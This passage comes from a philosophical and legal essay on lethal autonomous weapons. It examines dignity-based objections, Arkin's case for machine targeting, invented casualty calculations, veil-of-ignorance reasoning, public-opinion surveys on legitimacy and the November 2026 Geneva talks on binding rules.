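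"Dignity" is a vague word. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that people appeal to it both for and against physician-assisted suicide. He also warns against relying on disgust, or the "Yuck factor", since people find harmless things revolting and tolerate wicked ones. But critics of autonomous weapons use the word for several more specific claims, which can be judged separately.

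### The victim as a data point

Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote that letting a machine decide on the use of force may mean treating a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly object that the machine reduces its victim to a data point. They argue that nobody may treat a person as a mere object, and that an army does so when it lets a machine choose whom to kill, because the machine identifies people only by measurements that match a profile. Heller quotes all three but is not persuaded.

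Heller replies that much of modern war already works this way. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet can't see the people below. Gunners who fire back at the source of incoming shells kill men nobody has identified. In "signature strikes", American drones with human pilots attacked groups of men because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Heller also quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks conventional acts of war might share every feature of autonomous weapons that seems to threaten dignity.

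Leveringhaus makes the same point about the choice of victim. A human chooses to send the weapon after enemy soldiers, and the machine selects which of them to kill. But when a mortar crew fires at an enemy position, nobody may learn why one soldier died and his neighbour didn't, except that he was in the wrong place. If the crew didn't violate that soldier's dignity, it is hard to see how the machine violates its victim's.

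One could answer that the mortar crew and the bomber did violate dignity. Signature strikes had many critics, so resembling them is a poor defence of autonomous weapons. But Leveringhaus points out that if all impersonal killing violates dignity, the argument supports pacifism, and people who accept artillery can't use it against autonomous weapons alone.

Heller had compared autonomous weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that such a soldier may not know who is in the trees, but he does know what a human being is and what it means to kill one, which no machine understands. This difference is real but has little to do with data, since the soldier may have less information about his victim than the machine has. He could still recognise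 the victim as a person, which the machine couldn't do.

### Nobody who decides

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow tries to explain why that recognition matters. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that even in war, whatever one intentionally does to a person "must be aimed at him as a subject". On this view, a soldier who wonders whether the person in her sights is a civilian is already treating that person as someone who may have a right not to be shot. When a machine chooses, Sparrow writes, there is in some fundamental sense "no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.

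Sparrow himself raises the obvious reply that the machine may only be a tool, so the relationship that matters is the one between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow adds that the comparison might make people more uneasy about landmines rather than less uneasy about autonomous weapons.

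Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow faces a dilemma. A machine could come between the officer and her victim only if it were itself a moral agent, but a moral agent could recognise the victim's humanity, so that recognition would not be missing. Sparrow tries to avoid the dilemma by supposing a machine independent enough to blur the officer's intention but unable to care about anybody. Such a machine may be possible, but he concedes that some of the weapons in development when he wrote would probably have no agency at all, in which case the officer is the killer.

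Skerker and colleagues base their explanation on what soldiers have agreed to. Soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack, but they give up that right only to beings who can understand what a life is worth. A machine can't understand this, so an officer can't pass on to it the permission to kill. If she sends the machine anyway, she breaks the terms on which soldiers fight each other.

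This would explain how a soldier could have a complaint against the machine but not against an enemy sniper. It explains less about conscripts, who agreed to very little, and the article leaves aside the more complex argument about them. The reply that the machine is only a tool also applies here. If the officer is killing with the machine, she is using her own permission and hasn't handed it to anything. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people find these weapons grotesque, and they don't expect to convince sceptics.

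Sparrow ultimately bases his argument on convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person, not because it causes suffering. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. If most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, then an officer who sends one is showing contempt, even though she is the killer and the machine is her tool.

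Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply to Sparrow also called *Robots and Respect*, call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that respect extends to bystanders, so if an army may send soldiers and machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow answered that looking only at the civilians spared ignores what using the weapon expresses towards the people it targets, and that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues respond that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are considered evil because they cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Sparrow's example of corpses is a fair answer to that, since corpses don't suffer either.

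But Sparrow's argument depends on what people actually think. The survey he relied on showed hostility to the weapons, which people can feel without thinking them disrespectful. In a larger survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, most Americans thought death by autonomous drone no less dignified. Customs of respect can also give way to more urgent duties, as when rescuers disturb a grave to reach somebody trapped beneath it. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

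### Nobody who could show mercy

Heyns also objected that a machine's victims have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Leveringhaus develops a similar idea in his Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often held their fire even when ordered to shoot, but once an autonomous weapon has picked its target, no person can reconsider the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a sniper watches an enemy cook hang up his washing behind the lines. The law allows her to shoot him, but she decides not to. An autonomous gun programmed to attack anyone in that uniform would fire.

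This objection is about mercy, which the army doesn't owe the cook. If he had put his hands up, he would have a legal right to live, and shooting him would be illegal whether a machine or a sniper did it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* also stresses that humans can choose not to kill even where killing is permitted. For Leveringhaus, this choice matters because it can be good to spare someone whom one has every right to kill, particularly in war, where people become targets merely by being soldiers.

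Bombers are a problem for this argument too. NATO pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs at given coordinates without seeing anyone they might have pitied. Leveringhaus accepts that many existing weapons are worse in this respect than people assume, but notes that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. That decision allows only a limited kind of mercy, because the pilot can't respond to anything about the victim.

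An enemy's capacity for mercy isn't always a comfort to the victim. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, suggests that a person killed by a human may suffer the additional anguish of knowing that the killer could have spared him and wouldn't. The lawyer Jens David Ohlin points out that a machine would kill without racial or religious hatred. An army could also program the weapon to ignore certain targets, such as unarmed soldiers behind the lines. An unarmed cook would then be safer than he is with a sniper whose mood may change, though no rule would cover every situation in which a decent person might hesitate.

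Leveringhaus thinks the loss of mercy raises the standard that defenders of the weapons must meet, but that they could meet it if the weapons saved enough lives.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that anyone who would be troubled by sending a sociopathic soldier to war should be troubled by sending autonomous weapons. The soldier in their example takes no pleasure in hurting people, but the fact that an act would hurt someone is no reason for him not to do it. He joins the army of a country that is defending itself, obeys orders and the rules of war, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without any sense that their suffering is bad. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the example at length.

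The argument requires that people who decide matters of life and death do so for the right reasons. Acting for a reason probably requires beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness. If machines have none of these, they can't kill for the right reasons, even when they kill the right people.

Purves and Jenkins themselves later admitted, in an article with Skerker, that the concern about motives "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, this concern would favour replacing them with machines. Some soldiers evidently do kill with contempt or indifference. Heller quotes a drone pilot who had expected killing to change his life and found it was "like squashing an ant".

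Dombrovszki objects that driverless cars may also have to make choices that determine who dies, and hardly anybody wants to ban them for having no motives. The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because a death caused by a car is a failure, whereas an army sends the weapon out to kill people. Any need for reasons behind a death therefore applies to the weapon's main task.

The reply that the weapon is a tool applies here too. The officer who launches it has reasons, good or bad, even if the machine has none. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also wrote that cutting civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection.

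### Whether autonomy makes killing systematic

Most of the replies so far have pointed to an accepted weapon that shares the supposed fault. This works less well against Renic and Schwarz (2023), who think in *Crimes of Dispassion* that accepted practices already show the danger. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was done without passion, in reply to defenders of autonomous weapons, who often point to soldiers who murder out of rage or fear. Officials sorted people into categories, divided the work into small tasks and carried it out.

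They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three conditions that weaken moral restraint:

- Authorisation, in which somebody in authority takes over the moral decision.
- Routinisation, in which people concentrate on the details of a task and stop asking what it is for.
- Dehumanisation, in which the victims no longer count as people to whom moral rules apply.

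American commanders in Vietnam measured success by counting enemy bodies, which gave soldiers a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy. An American intelligence source quoted by Renic and Schwarz said that analysts in the later drone campaigns stopped using their targets' names and saw each one as a "selector". Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons reproduce three conditions of such killing. Operators defer to the machine as an authority, the work becomes a series of procedures, and the target exists only as a statistical pattern. The killers lose something too, because they no longer exercise the judgement that might have stopped them.

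*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) also uses Kelman's work and describes killing with these weapons as always systematic.

Humans pulled the triggers in Vietnam and flew the drones, so this history shows that systems can corrupt people who still make each decision. It is therefore equally an argument against having a human approve targets at speed. Schwarz and Renic make the same point about AI-assisted targeting, in which one person could approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

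The history of massacres also doesn't settle whether removing the human would make matters worse. An operator who no longer picks targets can't become callous about picking them, though a commander who sends out a thousand weapons might. Renic and Schwarz are predicting how armies will behave, and their prediction could be tested. They also believe that even a single accurate, lawful killing by machine wrongs its victim, because they think people should be free from attack by systems that can't weigh their moral worth. That claim isn't a testable prediction, and the history of massacres doesn't establish it.

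### Arkin's forecast

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case on the other side. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view, that machines could follow the laws of war without fail because they would never be angry, scared or vengeful. Fear matters most of these. A nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may shoot because he will die if he waits and is wrong. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait. Arkin also concluded, from evidence of how American soldiers in Iraq thought and behaved, that the human standard machines would have to beat is not very high.

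Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the software that would make the weapon follow the relevant ethical rules. Sparrow doubted that ethics consists of clear rules with a clear ranking, or that a machine could tell whether a soldier was too badly wounded to fight. But he accepted that machines might become more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft or tanks, where there are few civilians to confuse with the target.

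Sparrow also rejected Arkin's standard. He argued that a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, because we expect soldiers never to kill civilians carelessly, even if they seldom manage it. He is right about blame, but an army choosing between two ways to fight is deciding whether two or three civilians will die, not excusing anyone, and it is odd to call that difference irrelevant.

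In their 2025 article, Schwarz and Renic mostly attack the forecast that the machines will outperform humans morally, which they call "an article of faith". Heller had supported this forecast with two accuracy figures of about 95 per cent. One came from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods, and the other from a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

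Even a true accuracy figure of 95 per cent could mislead. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters, and a machine classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. It identifies 19 of the fighters but also marks 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters, so 72 per cent of the 68 people on its list are civilians. A sensible army would set the machine to be far more cautious, though it would then miss more fighters, and human soldiers make such mistakes too. The example shows only that accuracy on a balanced set of photographs is a poor guide to who would die in a town.

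Doubts about what AI can ever do have held up less well. In 2016 Jenkins and Purves pointed to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as proof that a machine can beat people without understanding what it is doing, and AI has advanced enormously since. Doubts about how AI will perform in war are stronger, because enemies hide, wear disguises and feed the machine false data, and nobody can collect good training examples of a battle that hasn't happened yet.

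Experience in 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the question. Humans chose where to attack in both the Zaporizhzhia drone strike and the Minab school strike, so neither is a fair test. There seem to be no public figures comparing civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled weapons on similar missions. Arkin's forecast is plausible for some tasks but unproven for those that matter most to civilians.

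### An invented sum

Suppose Arkin is right. In a hypothetical campaign, an army kills 100 people, of whom 12 are innocent if humans choose the targets and 8 are innocent if autonomous weapons do. Suppose also that each death by machine does an additional harm to dignity, measured as a fraction of the harm of an innocent death. The machines' total harm is then 8 plus 100 times that fraction, compared with 12 for the humans, so the machines are worse only if the fraction exceeds 0.04.

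Someone who prefers human control here must think that having a machine rather than a human decide to kill 25 people is at least as bad as one more innocent person dying. People will disagree about whether that is absurd.

The result depends heavily on which deaths carry the cost.

| Assumption (invented) | Machines are worse if the cost exceeds |
|---|---|
| All 100 deaths by machine carry the cost | 0.04 of a life |
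| Only the deaths of the 92 fighters carry it, because only soldiers had a contract to break | 0.043 |
| 30 of the 100 deaths under human control also carry it, because artillery caused them | 0.057 |
| Only the deaths of the 8 innocents carry it | 0.5 |
| All 100 carry it, but the machines kill 11 innocents instead of 8 | 0.01 |

If every death under human control involved the same loss of dignity as a death caused by a machine, as Heller's comparisons with bombers suggest, the losses would cancel out and the machines would always be the better choice. If the machines killed 12 innocents or more, any loss of dignity would be enough to reject them. The choice therefore depends as much on the forecast of deaths as on the philosophy. An army that thinks its machines are equally likely to kill 8 innocents or 16 should expect 12 deaths on average, and then even a slight concern for dignity would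 decide against using them.

Many defenders of dignity would refuse to do this sum, whatever figure replaced 0.04, because they regard dignity as a constraint, a limit on what one may do to people no matter how much good would come of crossing it. Suppose that a commander could frighten the enemy into sparing four villagers by executing one prisoner. Most people think he must not do it, even though it would save more lives than it took, and they don't reach that view by calculating what the prisoner's rights are worth. As Leveringhaus explains, moral theories of this kind forbid trading dignity against the total number of lives saved.

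The comparison with the prisoner has a weakness. If the commander refuses to execute him, the enemy kills the villagers, whereas in the campaign the army itself kills the four additional innocents. A defender of the constraint therefore can't say that someone else is responsible for their deaths, and has to tell their families that the army could have avoided killing them, but only by using a less respectful weapon on others. The defender could answer that the army had other options, such as slower and more careful human targeting, or calling off the attacks. That is often true, and it is a good reason to distrust a choice between exactly two weapons, but it doesn't help when those really are the only options.

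Heller thinks people who hold the constraint absolutely cannot be rebutted, because others either accept their premises or don't. Heyns's writing shows how hard it is to hold the constraint absolutely. In a 2013 report to the UN, he wrote that if machines could comply with the laws of war better than humans, there might even be an obligation to use them. In a later essay, he held that a human must decide "afresh" each time, even if the machine is more accurate. A middle position is that the constraint holds against small gains but gives way to very large ones. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concluded something close to this. Defenders of this position have to say how large the gain must be, and any number they choose will look arbitrary.

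### Whose objection it is

If the wrong is done to the victim, the victim should be able to waive the objection. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Those drones had human pilots, but a villager might reason the same way about an accurate autonomous weapon. Sparrow regards such consent as coerced, because the villagers can only choose which danger to face. He is right that their consent doesn't justify the attack, but it would still be good evidence of which weapon they prefer. A villager can also waive the objection only for herself, not for a fighter who lives nearby.

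Heller doubts that victims care whether a machine decided to kill them. Somebody under a long-range attack can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, and Heller expects most people to care more about surviving. But a person can be wronged without knowing it, as when a stranger secretly films her in the bath, so the victim's ignorance doesn't refute the objection.

The wrong may instead lie in the killer's attitude, or in what this way of killing does to the people who adopt it. Heller replies that the officer who launches the weapon can feel the weight of what she has done. She may, but Renic and Schwarz expect the system to make her callous. Or the wrong may lie in breaking a society's customs, as Sparrow argued, which leaves open whose customs count. For the treatment of corpses, the customs of the dead person's own people usually count. If the same is true of killing, a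 poll of Americans is the wrong evidence about a weapon used in Yemen.

On any of these accounts, the objection applies first to the side that uses the weapon, because that side chooses it. A citizen who believes in the objection has to oppose her own country's autonomous weapons as well as the enemy's, even when they would keep her country's soldiers alive. If she drops it in that case, she was probably objecting to the enemy. But if she thinks dignity can be weighed against lives, her soldiers' lives count too. If the machines in the invented campaign also saved five of the attackers, they would be worse only above a weight of 0.09 for the violation of dignity, rather than 0.04.

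People whose side uses the weapon may not think about the victim at all. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) writes that nobody had tested the common claim that drones and similar weapons win public support by dehumanising their targets. He distinguishes describing people as animals, which arouses disgust, from showing them as objects or data, which produces cold indifference. He and his colleagues have run a survey experiment on representative samples of Americans and Israelis that varies whether words or pictures present the target in a dehumanising way, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Lushenko expected the pictures to have more effect than the words, but the article gives no results.

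In Lushenko's earlier experiments on American drone strikes, changing the target's skin colour, sex or location did not raise support. Support was highest among people who were told none of these details. He takes this to suggest that the more the public knows about a target, the less it may support the strike. Humans controlled the strikes, so the finding is more about killing at a distance than about autonomy.

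## Deciding what acceptance shows about legitimacy

Suppose a careful poll finds that 70 per cent of a country's citizens think their government has the right to use autonomous weapons. The respondents were given a fair description and knew the alternatives and the risks. This result establishes perceived legitimacy in that country at that time, because perceived legitimacy consists only of such beliefs.

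Public acceptance of a strike doesn't establish its normative legitimacy, and a better poll wouldn't either. In a hypothetical war, 80 per cent of people in a country of 100 million think that one of their army's strikes was rightful, while 80 per cent of people in the country it hit, which has 10 million, think it was not. If a majority's belief could make a strike rightful, this one would be both rightful and wrongful. Calling it legitimate for one country and illegitimate for the other only repeats the poll results. If both populations are counted together, 82 million out of 110 million approve, or about 75 per cent, but by that standard a large country could justify any attack on a small one by approving of it.

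Majority support carries moral weight inside a democracy because voters who lose can try again at the next election and live under the same laws as the winners. The residents of a foreign village have no vote on the army that attacks it. Citizens can give their government authority over what is theirs, such as their taxes and, within limits, the safety of their own soldiers, but they can't give away a villager's claim not to be killed carelessly.

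Majorities can also be wrong about their own side. A third of the Americans who read Sagan and Valentino's story of a massacre in a just war called the soldiers' conduct ethical. The executions would have been no better if two-thirds had. By the same reasoning, autonomous weapons aren't wrong just because most people in a poll reject them.

### Approval from outside

A strike might be more legitimate if someone other than the attacker had to approve it. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Lushenko tested whether people think so. He studied beliefs about legitimacy, not compliance with international law, and his scenario did not describe the drone as autonomous.

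From 15 to 22 March 2021 he recruited 555 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone read that Country A had used a drone to kill a terrorist in Country B who was planning to attack Country A, and that the strike had caused one civilian casualty. One group read nothing else. The other four also read how Country A used drones and who approved its strikes, in each of the four possible combinations:

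- Country A either had a few drones, which it used as a battlefield tactic while preferring raids, or had the most drones in the world and built its strategy on them.
- Country A either "allows its allies to approve its drone strikes through coalition military operations" or struck without consulting other countries.

Respondents rated the strike's moral legitimacy at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. When Country A used drones only as a battlefield tactic, allied approval raised the rating by nearly a point. Only respondents who read about this case rated the strike significantly higher than the group that had read nothing extra. When Country A relied on drones for its whole strategy, the rating with allied approval was nearly three-quarters of a point lower, about the same as for strikes that no other country had approved.

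Respondents also held Country A nearly half a point more responsible for the casualty when it acted alone. Lushenko concludes that the public can absolve a country of blame if it uses drones tactically and submits to outside approval. That goes too far, because he bases it on finding no significant difference in responsibility ratings between respondents told that Country A did both and those who had read nothing extra. The second group had read about the same casualty, and presumably held Country A responsible for it to some extent. With only about 110 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of half a point.

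The approval came from Country A's allies. Lushenko associates this kind of constraint with "participatory" accountability, in which the people affected by power judge those who hold it, but nobody in Country B had a say. The additional point in the ratings shows that Americans value approval from the attacker's allies. Respondents' own attitudes mattered at least as much, since those who supported using force abroad rated the strikes well over a point higher than those who didn't.

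Outside approval could have moral value if allies refused strikes that were likely to kill too many people. The experiment can't show this, because the casualty was the same in every version.

Lushenko recommends surveys in the countries that drones target, but warns that field researchers there have trouble separating people's earlier beliefs from the effects of the strikes. He cites Neha Ansari, who interviewed 116 residents exposed to the American drone campaign in Pakistan. In 2013 President Obama began to require near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and civilian deaths fell from about 13 a month to one or fewer. Ansari found that the residents' view of the strikes improved, and one called the drone "a justice-delivering technology". Their approval had a better basis than the Americans' ratings, since it followed a fall in deaths among their neighbours. But it was still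 a belief about legitimacy, and the residents had no power to refuse the strikes.

### Whether everyone affected could agree

One way to include both sides is to require the agreement of everyone affected. In the invented raid on a rocket workshop, sending soldiers would kill an expected two soldiers and one villager, while sending autonomous weapons would kill an expected 1.5 villagers and no soldiers. The villagers would refuse the machines, the soldiers might refuse to go, and the fighters in the workshop would refuse both. No raid could then be legitimate, nor could any other act of war, including defence against an invasion, because enemies won't consent to being attacked.

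A more workable version, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. The fighters can't reasonably insist on being left alone to launch rockets at towns. A villager can reasonably reject a principle that lets an army put her in more danger whenever this spares its soldiers, if the army could instead use its machines more cautiously and accept losing more of them. A soldier can also reasonably reject being sent to die when machines used this way would do the job, so a raid that uses them cautiously passes the test.

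If cautious machines aren't available, one has to compare the soldiers' complaints with the villagers'. Suppose 20 soldiers take part and 1,000 people live in the village. Without the machines, each soldier faces a 1 in 10 chance of dying. Using them adds 1 in 2,000 to each villager's risk. An individual soldier therefore has a larger complaint than an individual villager. The villager could answer that the soldier belongs to the army that chose to come, and that she gets nothing from his safety.

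The test is hard to apply here because people at war also disagree about what is reasonable. The attacking army will call her refusal unreasonable, and she will say the same of its demand. Even Kasher, Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, who were not enemies, could not settle a similar question among themselves.

Governments can agree in peacetime on rules for wars they haven't yet fought, as nearly all of them have done with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Their agreement is real, but governments may accept rules that endanger their own border villages. If every government has to agree, any one can block a rule that nearly all the others want.

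### Accepting the weapon in the enemy's hands

Reciprocity is a less demanding test, which people meet if they approve of their own army's weapon and are willing to accept it in the enemy's hands. The test is useful if people assume the enemy will attack anyway and say which weapon they would rather it used, as the Open Roboethics initiative asked them to. Without that assumption, even rifles would fail, because nobody wants the enemy to have any weapon that works.

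Suppose the enemy will make the same raid on a workshop next to one of our own villages. Most of us would rather they sent soldiers, because the machines would kill more of our villagers. Anyone who approves of the machines only when our side uses them has failed the test, and her approval evidently depends more on which side she is on than on the weapon.

She can still pass by accepting the exchange as a whole. If both armies switch to machines, her country loses half as many people, and she may honestly think that worthwhile. But the switch spares soldiers and puts people who live near the border at greater risk, so a resident of the capital can accept it more easily than a border resident can. Whether "we" would accept it therefore depends on which residents are asked.

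The deeper objection is that the reciprocity test exposes hypocrites but lets sincere fanatics pass. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who based much of his ethics on a similar test, admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that a Nazi might sincerely accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. A general who thinks that villagers everywhere must take their chances would accept the enemy's machines and pass, but his consistency would not make the villagers on either side any safer. A government whose enemy can't build such weapons can also promise reciprocity without risk. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it.

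### Choosing without knowing one's side

The third approach hides from people which side they are on. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. She would pick whatever gave people the best prospects on average. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also hid people's positions from them, behind a "veil of ignorance", but he argued that they would have no grounds for assigning probabilities and too much at stake to gamble, so they would choose the arrangement in which the worst position was as good as possible.

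Rawls designed this rule for a society's basic institutions, not for military raids. When he discussed war, he imagined representatives of nations who didn't know how strong their own nation was, and thought they would forbid methods that encourage contempt for human life. Still, both his rule and Harsanyi's can be applied to the workshop raid, using a person's chance of dying to measure how bad their position is.

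With 20 soldiers and 1,000 villagers, both rules favour sending machines. Harsanyi's rule does so because someone equally likely to be any of these 1,020 people has a 0.29 per cent chance of dying if soldiers go and 0.15 per cent if machines go. Rawls's rule does so because the worst position is that of a soldier on the raid, who has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

The rules give different answers when the danger to civilians is more concentrated. Suppose the army needs 200 soldiers, and the workshop stands beside a hamlet of 50 people. The expected deaths are the same as before, and the table again omits the fighters in the workshop.

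| Chance of dying (invented) | Soldiers go | Autonomous weapons go | Autonomous weapons go, used cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 soldiers | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of the 50 residents | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Someone equally likely to be any of the 250 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Harsanyi's rule still favours the machines over the soldiers, because the machines halve the average risk. Rawls's rule now favours the soldiers, because the residents are worst off in both raids and face a 2 per cent risk with soldiers instead of 3 per cent with machines. Following Rawls's rule means 1.5 more deaths on average. Harsanyi thought this reasoning was absurd, and wrote that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. A follower of Rawls could answer that the person crossing the street benefits from reaching the other side, while the residents get nothing from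 the soldiers' safety.

Both rules support cautious machines, at least if Rawls's rule breaks the tie at 2 per cent in the soldiers' favour. Neither answers the dignity objection, because someone behind the veil of ignorance may care about how she dies as well as how likely she is to die. Since she might be one of the fighters, she would have to decide how much extra risk she would accept to have a person rather than a machine choose her as a target.

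The most serious difficulty with the veil is that it hides which army is the aggressor. Even if the soldiers on the raid are invaders, their lives count for as much as those of the people in the hamlet, which looks wrong to anyone who thinks an aggressor's soldiers have less claim to safety. One could tell the choosers which army is the aggressor but not which side they belong to. They might then write one rule for defenders and a stricter one for invaders. In practice, every government would claim the defenders' rule. That is a good reason for the law to bind both armies equally, but not a reason to think their attacks are equally legitimate.

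### Self-driving cars

The veil of ignorance partly exists on the road, because the same person may ride in a self-driving car in the morning and walk in front of one in the afternoon. Passengers and pedestrians also vote in the same elections. Even so, people's answers change depending on whether they take the position of a passenger or a pedestrian.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but mainly for other people to ride in. It reports online surveys of Americans from 2015, when hardly anybody had ridden in a self-driving car. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car,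 from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

Later experiments found a similar effect. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou, Mitkidis and colleagues (2019) reported that people who took the passenger's perspective became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, and people who took the pedestrian's became less willing. Huang, Greene and Bazerman tried to counteract such effects in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019). Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected. They were then more inclined than others to favour saving the most lives, including in a policy question about self-driving cars. This is encouraging for the veil as a practical method, but it isn't evidence against Rawls,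 because the assumption of equal chances is Harsanyi's, not his.

The people who build self-driving cars disagree about whether the machine decides anything. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts between March 2022 and July 2023, including 33 with direct experience of developing the cars and three involved in regulating them. Sixteen thought that a car's fatal decisions were made elsewhere, mostly by its designers, which is also Heller's view of autonomous weapons. Others thought the car lacked something that a decision to kill requires, such as empathy or intuition, and one found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird".

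Some experts objected that cars with the same software would all react the same way in an emergency, whereas human drivers react differently. This objection also applies to weapons. One expert thought society would lose something if that variety disappeared, but another welcomed the uniformity because programmers would have to write down society's principles. Six worried that nobody could trace why a car had acted as it did, while a few would have preferred the car to a human driver if its reasoning were open to inspection. One wanted a human to approve either the rule or the action. When an army launches an autonomous weapon under a commander's targeting rules, a human has approved the rule but not the action.

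Interviews of this kind show the range of opinions but not how common each one is, and these experts all spoke as makers, researchers or regulators, none as pedestrians. But pedestrians can vote out a government that lets dangerous cars onto the road, so a majority's support for a traffic rule is good evidence of its legitimacy. Such support is weaker evidence when the people harmed by errors are outsiders. If a government used software to sort asylum claims, for example, its citizens might be happy with the results, but the applicants would have no vote.

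### The legal argument from public conscience

In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, and cited polls and government statements as evidence of the public conscience. The strength of this argument depends on how the clause is read, and lawyers have never agreed on that. Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997) set out three readings. On the narrowest, the clause is only a reminder that customary law continues to apply where treaties are silent. On a broader one, an act isn't permitted merely because no treaty forbids it. On the broadest, armies must obey the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience as well as treaties and custom.

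Polls are irrelevant to the narrowest reading of legitimacy. They help a little on the broader one, since widespread unease is a reason not to treat the absence of a treaty as permission. This reason doesn't depend on an exact percentage. It also holds even though opinion shifts with framing, because people who are unsure about a weapon haven't approved it.

Only the broadest reading of the Martens Clause could turn opposition into a prohibition, and the precedent isn't promising. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause applied to them but did not conclude that using them would be illegal in every circumstance. Allison and colleagues found a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons than Rosendorf and colleagues found to autonomous ones, as far as such different experiments can be compared.

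For opposition to be a dictate of public conscience, the public as a whole would also have to demand it. Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons disappeared when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other nations had built them first, and when participants in the 2022 drone experiment read that the autonomous drone was more accurate. Carpenter could reasonably reply that conscience is whatever opposition remains after such temptations. About a third of respondents remained opposed in each case, though the questions were so different that the similarity is partly coincidence. A third of Americans can be right, but their opposition isn't evidence of what the public as a whole demands.

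A poll could carry more legal weight if opposition held up after people had read fair information about errors, and if the opponents included people who thought that their own soldiers would die without the weapons. Opposition should also appear on both sides of a conflict, since the clause protects the people whom a weapon may hit. No poll or experiment to date comes close to this standard. The lack of such evidence equally weakens an official's claim that the public conscience has accepted the weapons.

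The most consistent finding is that people in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed wanted humans to control life-and-death decisions. That could support a legal duty to keep some human control, but the same people disagreed about an autonomous defence system, so we can't tell from the poll how much control the law should require. Somebody has to write that rule, as governments did for blinding lasers in 1995, when they banned the weapons before any army had used them widely.

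### The state of international rules in December 2026

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At a week-long meeting in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

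Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol, but by Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. It then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but both were gone by half past three.

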